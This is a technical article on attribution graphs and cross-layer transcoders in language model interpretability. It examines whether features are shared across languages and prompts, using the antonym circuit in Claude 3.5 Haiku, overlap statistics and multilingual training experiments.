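# Features shared across languages and contexts in language model attribution graphs

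## How attribution graphs are built and what counts as sharing

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model takes to reach a particular output. Its nodes represent patterns that are active inside the model while it processes a prompt, and its edges show how strongly each pattern raises or lowers other patterns and the final output. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network does from its internal workings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

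Some of the same features appeared in graphs for very different prompts. Features that were active when the model looked for the opposite of an English word were also active for French and Chinese words, and a feature that handles sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in journal citations. One possible explanation is that the model has general-purpose features that it uses wherever they apply. How far the graphs support this explanation depends on what counts as "the same feature" and on how researchers build the graphs, since nearly every step involves an approximation or a judgment call.

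### Transformers and superposition

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, a name from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

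Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a large collection of simple units called neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly like this, with $x$ for the residual stream at one position:

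$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Both steps are additions, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier blocks wrote into it. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a given earlier step contributed to a later one. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

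Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a model's steps by following individual neurons. The standard explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network can represent a feature, such as "this text is about Texas", as a direction in its internal activity. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. So a network can store far more features than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference, where one active feature makes several others look slightly active too.

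Representing more features than there are dimensions is only worthwhile when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition that the number of features active at once is much smaller than the number of neurons, which is much smaller than the total number of features. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to represent several features.

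It is now less clear how much this makes neurons hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied neurons inside the MLP block, before the block mixes them into its output, whereas earlier comparisons had used the mixed output. They also used a better method of assigning credit to each neuron. About 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, were then enough to reproduce nearly all of its preference for the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. A circuit (the set of parts and connections that produces a given behaviour) made of neurons was about as small as one made of learned features. This weakens the case for learned features but doesn't eliminate it, because a neuron in a small circuit may still respond to unrelated things in other contexts.

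### Training the transcoder

A transcoder is a second network, much wider than an MLP block, that researchers train to imitate the block using units that are seldom active. Those units are the features. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, each MLP block gets its own transcoder, which computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

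Here $x$ is the input to the MLP block, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $z$ lists how active each feature is. Every feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines when the feature becomes active, and its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) determines what the feature then adds to the output. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

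The first term penalises inaccurate imitation and the second penalises feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The more familiar sparse autoencoder has the same architecture but learns to reproduce its own input. It can show what a model represents at some point, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of computation. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

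Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in it still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it contributes to the imitation of that layer's MLP block and of all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the feature activities there and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the imitated MLP output:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

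JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold. The loss again has two parts, now summed over layers, with $y^{\ell}$ for the true MLP output and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ for all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined together:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

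The tanh function levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly active one, which makes the penalty close to a count of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

Cross-layer transcoders write to many layers because models tend to amplify the same signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with one transcoder per layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes graphs much easier to read, though the collapsed path may no longer follow the original model's route.

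### From replacement model to graph

Replacing the MLP blocks with the trained features gives the replacement model, which only roughly matches the original. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token about half the time. Researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add to each layer an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation, and they hold fixed the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales the stream before each block. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input. The error terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs themselves and cannot be interpreted.

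With those quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, and everything between features is addition and multiplication by constants. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

the activity of the source on this prompt times the weight of the connection. The edges that arrive at a feature add up exactly to the input on which its threshold acts. In that sense the graph is a full account of why the feature became active, within the local replacement model.

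The weight has two parts, and the difference between them matters for any claim about sharing. One part runs straight along the residual stream: the source writes its decoder vectors into the stream and the target reads them there with its encoder vector. This is the virtual weight,

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. It contains only trained parameters, so it is the same on every prompt. Suppose that it is 0.5. If the source has activity 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, it contributes 2 to the target on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, through the same connection. The other part of the weight runs through attention heads. What a head does to the information it carries is fixed by training, but how much it carries from one position to another depends on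 the attention pattern and so on the prompt. Two features at different token positions have no link except through attention.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to use virtual weights as a wiring diagram that holds for all prompts, but interference made this difficult. Because millions of features write to the same stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, and some pairs have a large one although they are never active together. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games made no sense until the researchers reweighted them by how often the two features were active at once. For two-digit addition, they could restrict the analysis to features active on such problems, and most of the connections were interpretable without reweighting.

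An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but because the attention patterns are frozen, it can't show why the head moved information from that position rather than another.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on, and the whole series has a closed form:

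$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$B$ gives each node's total influence on the output, direct and indirect. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of that influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, and changing the node threshold can greatly change a graph's size. One graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, had 137 nodes when the node threshold was 90%, 55 at the default and 27 at 70%.

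Researchers then sort the remaining features into supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on the prompt. They label each feature by reading examples of text on which it is active, then group the features by hand. In a prompt about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped all three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would automate part of this work. Each supernode reflects a judgment about one prompt, so two graphs can both have a supernode labelled "say a capital" that contains different features. Ameisen and colleagues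 acknowledge that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalizes across prompts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, a "Dallas" supernode promotes a "Texas" supernode, and a "capital" supernode promotes one for saying a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" supernodes both feed into features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

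An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a feature's activity in the original model and observing the effects. They usually compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and then let the model run freely except that its attention patterns stay frozen. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value. An edge is defined as the direct linear effect of one feature on another, so those direct effects are almost guaranteed to appear. The informative results are the indirect effects on later features and, above all, the change in the model's answer.

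When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model stopped naming capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from the graph of a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

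The result has held up outside Anthropic's model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the swap in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, using *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activity. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Arora and colleagues found the same structure in Llama 3.1 8B without using a transcoder. They picked 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand, and these fell into six groups that matched the supernodes. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model gave the capitals of other states.

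### Four things "shared" can mean

When researchers compare graphs for two prompts to see whether the model used the same parts for both, the weakest claim they can make is that the same feature is *active* on both prompts. They can check this without a graph by comparing two lists of active features. A couple of hundred features are active at every token, some of them for properties as broad as the language of the text, so some coincidental overlap is unavoidable. A feature can also be active without contributing anything to the answer.

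Saying that the feature *influences* both answers is a stronger claim. To support it, the feature has to survive pruning in both graphs or, better, both answers have to change when researchers suppress the feature. Many active features can fail these tests. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model one question in three languages and sorted 27 features into multilingual supernodes. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. Some of the other ten may have fallen just short of the pruning threshold in one language, but a pruned graph doesn't show whether a missing feature was close to the threshold or had no effect.

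A feature might also have the *same role*, with the same inputs and the same effects on both prompts. The virtual weight between two features never varies, so if both are active at the same position on two prompts, the method guarantees that the graphs will show the same residual connection, however little the prompts have in common. A test for the same role therefore has to compare which upstream features are active, what attention brings in, and which downstream features pass their thresholds, since these can vary. In a partial example from Arora and colleagues, turning down a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron's effect on the output was stable across this narrow family of questions, but the result doesn't establish whether its inputs are equally stable.

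Finally, a feature may *transfer*, meaning that researchers can insert it from one prompt into another and the computation still works. The California swap is an example. The California features were not in the original Dallas graph, so the four claims do not each depend on the one before. The swap suggests that the later steps can work with a different US state. However, a California feature at ten times its normal activity might promote "Sacramento" by association, whatever the question was. A useful check would be whether the same features produce a different answer to a different question about the state. Lindsey and colleagues also found that transfer comes in degrees, since some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention before the answer changed.

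Research on whole circuits also has to distinguish between sharing parts and being interchangeable. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) extracts a circuit for each of several tasks, using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. For each pair of tasks, it reports how many parts the circuits share and, separately, how well one task's circuit works for the other task. Two circuits may share most of their parts and still fail to substitute for each other because one crucial part is missing.

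### Measuring overlap

For the number of parts in common, the usual statistic is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets, and it tends to look low. Two sets of 100 features with 20 in common have a union of 180 and an overlap of 0.11, although each shares a fifth of its features with the other. Unequal sizes lower the score further. A set of 100 features entirely inside a set of 1,000 scores only 0.1.

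The meaning of an overlap score depends on what goes into the sets. Lindsey and colleagues counted every feature that was active anywhere in the translated paragraphs they compared, so their score measures how many active features the translations share. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) scored MLP units by their estimated effect on the model's answer and kept the top 1%, so their overlap covers only the units estimated to influence the answer most.

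Any such figure needs a chance level beside it. Take N units and draw two random selections, each containing a fraction p of them. A given unit lands in both with probability p², so the expected intersection is p²N and the union is 2pN − p²N. To a good approximation,

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2 N}{2pN - p^2 N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For p = 0.01, the overlap expected by chance is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. De Varda and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.145 between the units for sums in digits and those for sums in English words. This is 29 times the chance level and means that the two selections share about a quarter of their units. The chance level rises quickly with the size of the selection, to about 0.05 for two random selections of 10% of the units and about 0.33 for two random halves.

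Random selection is also an easy baseline to exceed, because some units are active on almost any input and will push the overlap of two unrelated tasks well above p/(2 − p). A comparison with unrelated material is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues made one by measuring the overlap between paragraphs that were not translations of each other. Even an overlap far above both baselines does not show what role the shared units play. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell that two formats engage the same units, but not what those units compute.

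A feature that recurs across languages and contexts can be read in two ways. It may be a reusable unit with a stable content and role, which can be changed separately and combined with different features, as when California replaced Texas. Or it may be one part of an entangled computation that is spread across many behaviours, with no stable role outside that computation.

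## The antonym circuit in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in three languages: *The opposite of "small" is "*, *Le contraire de "petit" est "* and *"小"的反义词是"*. The model completed them with "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big". The prompts have almost nothing in common on the surface, and the Chinese one even puts "small" before "antonym". The model could therefore have a separate circuit for each language or one circuit that serves all three.

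Lindsey and colleagues divided the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand (small) and a language. They found from the graphs that the model handles the operation and the operand largely with features common to all three prompts, and tracks the language with features specific to each language.

### From "small" to "large"

The French graph is described in the most detail. Its earliest features respond to particular French tokens. The tokenizer splits "contraire" into "contr" and "aire", so the model has to rejoin them before features for the idea of an opposite can become active. The word "petit" activates a group of features that respond to smallness in several languages.

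Most of the remaining steps take place at the last token, the quotation mark that opens the answer. The middle layers at this token have a group of antonym features, which in other texts are active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. They also have a group of "say large" features, which promote words for largeness in several languages. The antonym features help the smallness features activate the "say large" features. The simplified diagrams leave out another group, labelled "predict size", which has a weaker effect.

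Information about the language follows a separate path. In the first few layers at the last token, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a French document. Both groups activate output features that promote French words for "large". The language-specific parts of the Chinese and English graphs are arranged in much the same way, with their own quotation-mark features in the corresponding place, although English also seems to be the model's default output language.

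### Replacing one part at a time

If the operation, operand and language are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with swaps like the one that replaced Texas with California. They settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

| Change | Source of the inserted features | Strength (old / new group) | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
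|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | −5× / +6× | "little" | "minuscule" | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Small to hot | English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot" | −0.5× / +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" | Chinese for "cold" |
| Output language | Language features for a different language | −5× / +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

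The strengths are multiples of a feature's natural activity, so +6× for the synonym features means six times their activity on the synonym prompt. For "minuscule" and "froid", the model's next token was only the beginning of the word ("min" and "f").

The synonym swap replaced the antonym features with synonym features from the same depth in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "say large" features, both shared and language-specific, then fell to 0–20% of their usual activity. Features upstream of the change kept their usual activity, but this isn't evidence about the circuit, because information in a transformer flows only to later layers and later tokens.

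The inserted synonym features had to reach about four times their natural activity before the answer changed. This crossover point was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the later steps respond to the English-derived features in much the same way whatever the prompt's language. But activity this high is well above what later layers normally receive. The experiment shows that the model can respond to a strong synonym signal with a suitable word in each language, but it does not show how much the same features contribute at ordinary levels.

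Replacing "small" with "hot" needed a much weaker intervention. Many features at the word "small" seemed to respond to little besides that word, so the researchers chose the ones that most influenced the answer, and these represented size. They replaced them with heat features at only 1.5 times their natural activity. The "say large" features fell to 12% or less of their usual level, while the feature groups for the operation and the language stayed between 99% and 110%.

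This is the most convincing of the three experiments because the inserted features were close to their natural strength, and to produce "froid" the model had to combine heat features from an English prompt with the operation and language that the French prompt set. As with California and "Sacramento", though, the heat features might promote "cold" by association alone. Inserting the heat and synonym features together would test this. If the features combine freely, the model should answer with something like "warm".

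To change the language, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the early quotation-mark and beginning-of-document features. They tested English to Chinese, Chinese to French and French to English, and each time the model gave a word for "big" in the new language. The output features for the old language fell to between 18% and 39% of their usual activity. On the French and Chinese prompts, the shared antonym and "say large" groups stayed slightly above their usual level. On the English prompt, the antonym group fell to about two thirds of its usual level and the "say large" group to about three quarters. Although the model still answered correctly, the language features were not completely independent of the rest of the circuit at this intervention strength.

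### Twenty shared features or ten

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only ten (37%) had enough influence to survive pruning in all three graphs. A feature can be equally active on two prompts but differ in influence, because its influence also depends on what comes after it. For example, the shared "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages. Pruning also ranks features against others in the same graph, so a feature may drop out of the French graph because French output features account for more of the total influence.

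The remaining seven features were not active on all three prompts, although the researchers had put them in multilingual groups. So the same group can be part of the circuit in all three languages, with somewhat different features active in each. Some of this variation could come from the transcoder's training, which may split one general concept into several narrower features.

Neither percentage measures how much of the whole circuit is independent of language, because the researchers selected the 27 features for looking multilingual, which left language-specific features out of the denominator. The interventions support transfer at the level of the group, since a set of smallness features can be exchanged for a set of heat features and the later steps still work. Because each intervention changed a whole group, they don't show whether any individual feature is independent of language.

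A few other translated prompts show more clearly how much influence shared features can have. Lindsey and colleagues traced prompts about the color of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold in the same three languages. This time they displayed only features that were active in every language. Those features made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in each graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths through the graph passed through them. A small set of shared features can evidently account for much of the computation, though the amount varies widely between prompts.

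### The step through attention

The graph leaves out part of the most important step, which turns "small" into "large". In the French example, the antonym features seem to act mainly by changing where certain attention heads attend. Those heads then carry over information about smallness in a form that activates the "say large" features. The graph can't show this effect because its attention patterns are frozen. Lindsey and colleagues drew the connection as a dotted line and called the case a kind of counterexample that demonstrates a weakness of their method.

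This may also explain why the synonym swap needed a much stronger intervention than the experiment with the heat features. If the researchers also froze attention during the synonym swap, as they usually do, the synonym features could not redirect any heads and had to change the answer by other routes. The heat features would not have needed to redirect heads, because the heads were already attending to the adjective and only the information there had changed. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

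Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the French prompt with a method that fills in part of the missing step. They start from the score that a head gives to an earlier token, which depends on the residual stream at two positions: the one that receives information (the query) and the one that supplies it (the key). If each stream is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

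$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\,b_j\,\left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_j\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the query position, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned for each head, and the remainder contains bias terms and whatever the features don't reproduce. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention to that token. For this analysis, Kamath and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream rather than from the cross-layer transcoder. They also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

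A limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" on the query side and for adjectives on the key side helped direct these heads' attention. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to output "grand" and shifted towards "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. The method explains only the attention score for each token. How much a head attends to a token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and the researchers have to look for this competition by hand.

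This result makes the earlier synonym experiment harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got synonyms by suppressing the antonym features and inserting synonym features at the same time, but Kamath and colleagues got them by suppression alone. Some of the earlier effect may therefore have come from removing the antonym operation, after which the model falls back on words close to "small". The two groups of features are not simple opposites. Every pair of synonym and antonym features has encoder vectors that point in broadly similar directions, and even the most opposed pair of decoder vectors is only slightly opposed. So suppressing one group is not equivalent to activating the other, and it remains unclear how much each change contributed to the earlier effect.

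*Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* provides independent support for heads that produce opposites. These heads seem to reverse certain directions in the space of word meanings and keep others, such as the category that "north" and "south" share. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions was inconclusive. It would still be risky to assume that the heads in the French circuit exist to produce opposites. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of text and found that a head's general behavior rarely matches what one narrow task suggests. For example, an early-layer head that other researchers had studied for its role in measuring line width also connected the two halves of split years and the fragments of long words.

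### Beyond three prompts

The successful swaps rule out three completely separate circuits. If the French circuit could use only French representations, heat features from an English prompt should not have led it to "froid". But all the inserted features, for both the operation and the operand, came from English prompts. The swaps therefore show that features found in English work in French and Chinese, but not whether features found in Chinese would work equally well in French. If they did, that would be better evidence that the shared representations favor no language.

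Testing one adjective in three widely used languages also doesn't show how common this arrangement is. "Small" and "large" are among the most familiar antonyms, and a model might process rarer pairs differently. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compares an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. Researchers have to compare many related prompts to recover the general procedure.

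Arora and colleagues did this for antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 54 prompts that covered six adjectives (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages. For each neuron, they calculated how reliably its contribution to the answer separated prompts with a given property, such as being in Arabic or asking about "hot", from prompts without it. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished languages, and tens distinguished either the adjective or its scale, such as temperature. The neurons for adjectives were in the early and middle layers, those for scales only in the middle layers, and those for languages throughout the model, with a large peak near the end. This layout is close to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it holds across more words and languages than were tested there.

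The antonym operation was harder to find. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that represented it on every prompt, although their study of state capitals had found one such neuron for the idea of a capital. The operation may be spread over several neurons. Their method also holds attention patterns fixed when it assigns credit, so it would tend to miss neurons that work by changing where heads attend. The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to work this way.

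They also found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) also give a reason to be careful about this part of the circuit in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then built cross-layer transcoders for them. On a prompt that asked for the opposite of "men" and ended with a quotation mark, they found early features that indicated the output language, much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such features were not consistently present on other kinds of prompts. Harrasse and colleagues could switch the output language through a small set of frequently active features in the last layers. The early quotation-mark features may therefore be important because of how Lindsey and colleagues punctuated their prompts.

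## How common language-independent features are, and what stays language-specific

The antonym circuit is only one case of a model using the same features in three languages. Evidence that such features are widespread goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages. One, according to Anthropic, was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. But Templeton and colleagues examined only one layer, halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their result doesn't indicate how common such features are in other layers.

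Earlier that year, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had found signs that English has a special role in the internal processing of Llama-2, an open model whose training data was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". On prompts like this, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word, "flower", had a higher probability than the Chinese word, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

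Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that it translates into English and back. Much of the residual stream in the middle layers pointed in directions that have little to do with any output token, and the lens can't detect those directions.

### Overlap between translated paragraphs

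Lindsey and colleagues estimated how common shared features are in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They then measured the overlap in active features for each pair of languages at each layer, and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. This makes sense if the early layers assemble tokens into words and the late layers turn ideas back into tokens, since both steps depend on the language.

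Haiku's overlap was also higher than a smaller model's, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku. The Chinese pairs are more informative because English and French have many names and word fragments in common, so shared spelling may activate a feature in both versions of a paragraph. This is much less likely with Chinese, although a Chinese translation still keeps the numbers of the original, and the baseline of unrelated paragraphs doesn't correct for that.

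Anthropic describes this as shared circuitry increasing with scale, but two models are weak evidence for that claim. The models may differ in training data as well as size, and each needs its own set of learned features. If the smaller model's features split concepts by language more often, its measured overlap would be lower even if the model itself processed the languages the same way. A convincing test would need several models that differ only in size, with comparable feature sets for each.

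Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, provides numbers for a different model, the open Gemma-3-27B. Karne compared the autoencoder features active at the last token of each version of 300 sentences. Serbian was useful because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the script can change while everything else stays the same.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap across layers |
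|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The autoencoders allowed only about 10 to 20 active features per token. If two texts each activate 15, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. The overlap between the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Rewording a sentence within English lowers the overlap to 0.63, so the best possible score in practice is well below 1. The general pattern held in smaller Gemma models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and with other autoencoder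 settings.

Some features that texts share have little to do with what the texts are about. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits the features that were most consistently active across six languages just before a model gave a numerical answer. They responded to punctuation before the answer, to words that introduce it (such as "is" and its equivalents), and to the start of a new step or format. These features are language-independent but would be active whatever the problem was about. A baseline of unrelated texts corrects for them best when those texts have the same format as the problems.

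### Training with more English, less English and none

Claude, Llama and Gemma were all trained on a lot of English, so their shared features might depend on English as a bridge between the other languages. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training their own models. Four had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters each, and were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20%, the same as every other language, to 90%, with the rest split evenly among the other four. Another model was trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The researchers trained the tokenizers and cross-layer transcoders on all the languages equally, so that any bias would come from the models.

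They measured how multilingual each feature is with an entropy score. Let $A_l$ be the number of text samples in language $l$ on which the feature is active. The score is

$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{k} A_{k}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and a feature that is active in only one scores 0. A feature that is active equally often in only two languages scores ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43. A feature with 80% of its active samples in English and 5% in each of the other languages scores slightly more, about 0.48, so features with similar intermediate scores can be distributed very differently across languages. Harrasse and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often the feature is active, then averaged over each layer.

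The average was low in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle and fell again before the output. The paper calls this "U-shaped", but the curve is an upside-down U. The same pattern appeared at every share of English tested and in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model that Harrasse and colleagues had not trained. The model without English also showed it, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so the middle layers can share features across languages without English or any other dominant language.

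Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space an architectural property. Their smaller models complicate this, because the score in a four-layer model was about the same in every layer. They suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But the four-layer models were also trained on different data, simple stories translated into the five languages, so the comparison can't show whether depth or training data explains the difference.

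The entropy score also doesn't measure whether a feature means the same thing in each language. A feature for commas could score 1, and so could a feature that responds to unrelated words in five languages. Attribution graphs are better evidence. Harrasse and colleagues drew them for sentences about the seasons and the days of the week, among others, and found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. The circuits for determiners (words like "the" and "a") were largely language-specific.

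Raising the share of English in the training data increased the overlap between English features and those of the other languages from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%. The shared features seem to shift towards English when it dominates the data, although they also form when it doesn't.

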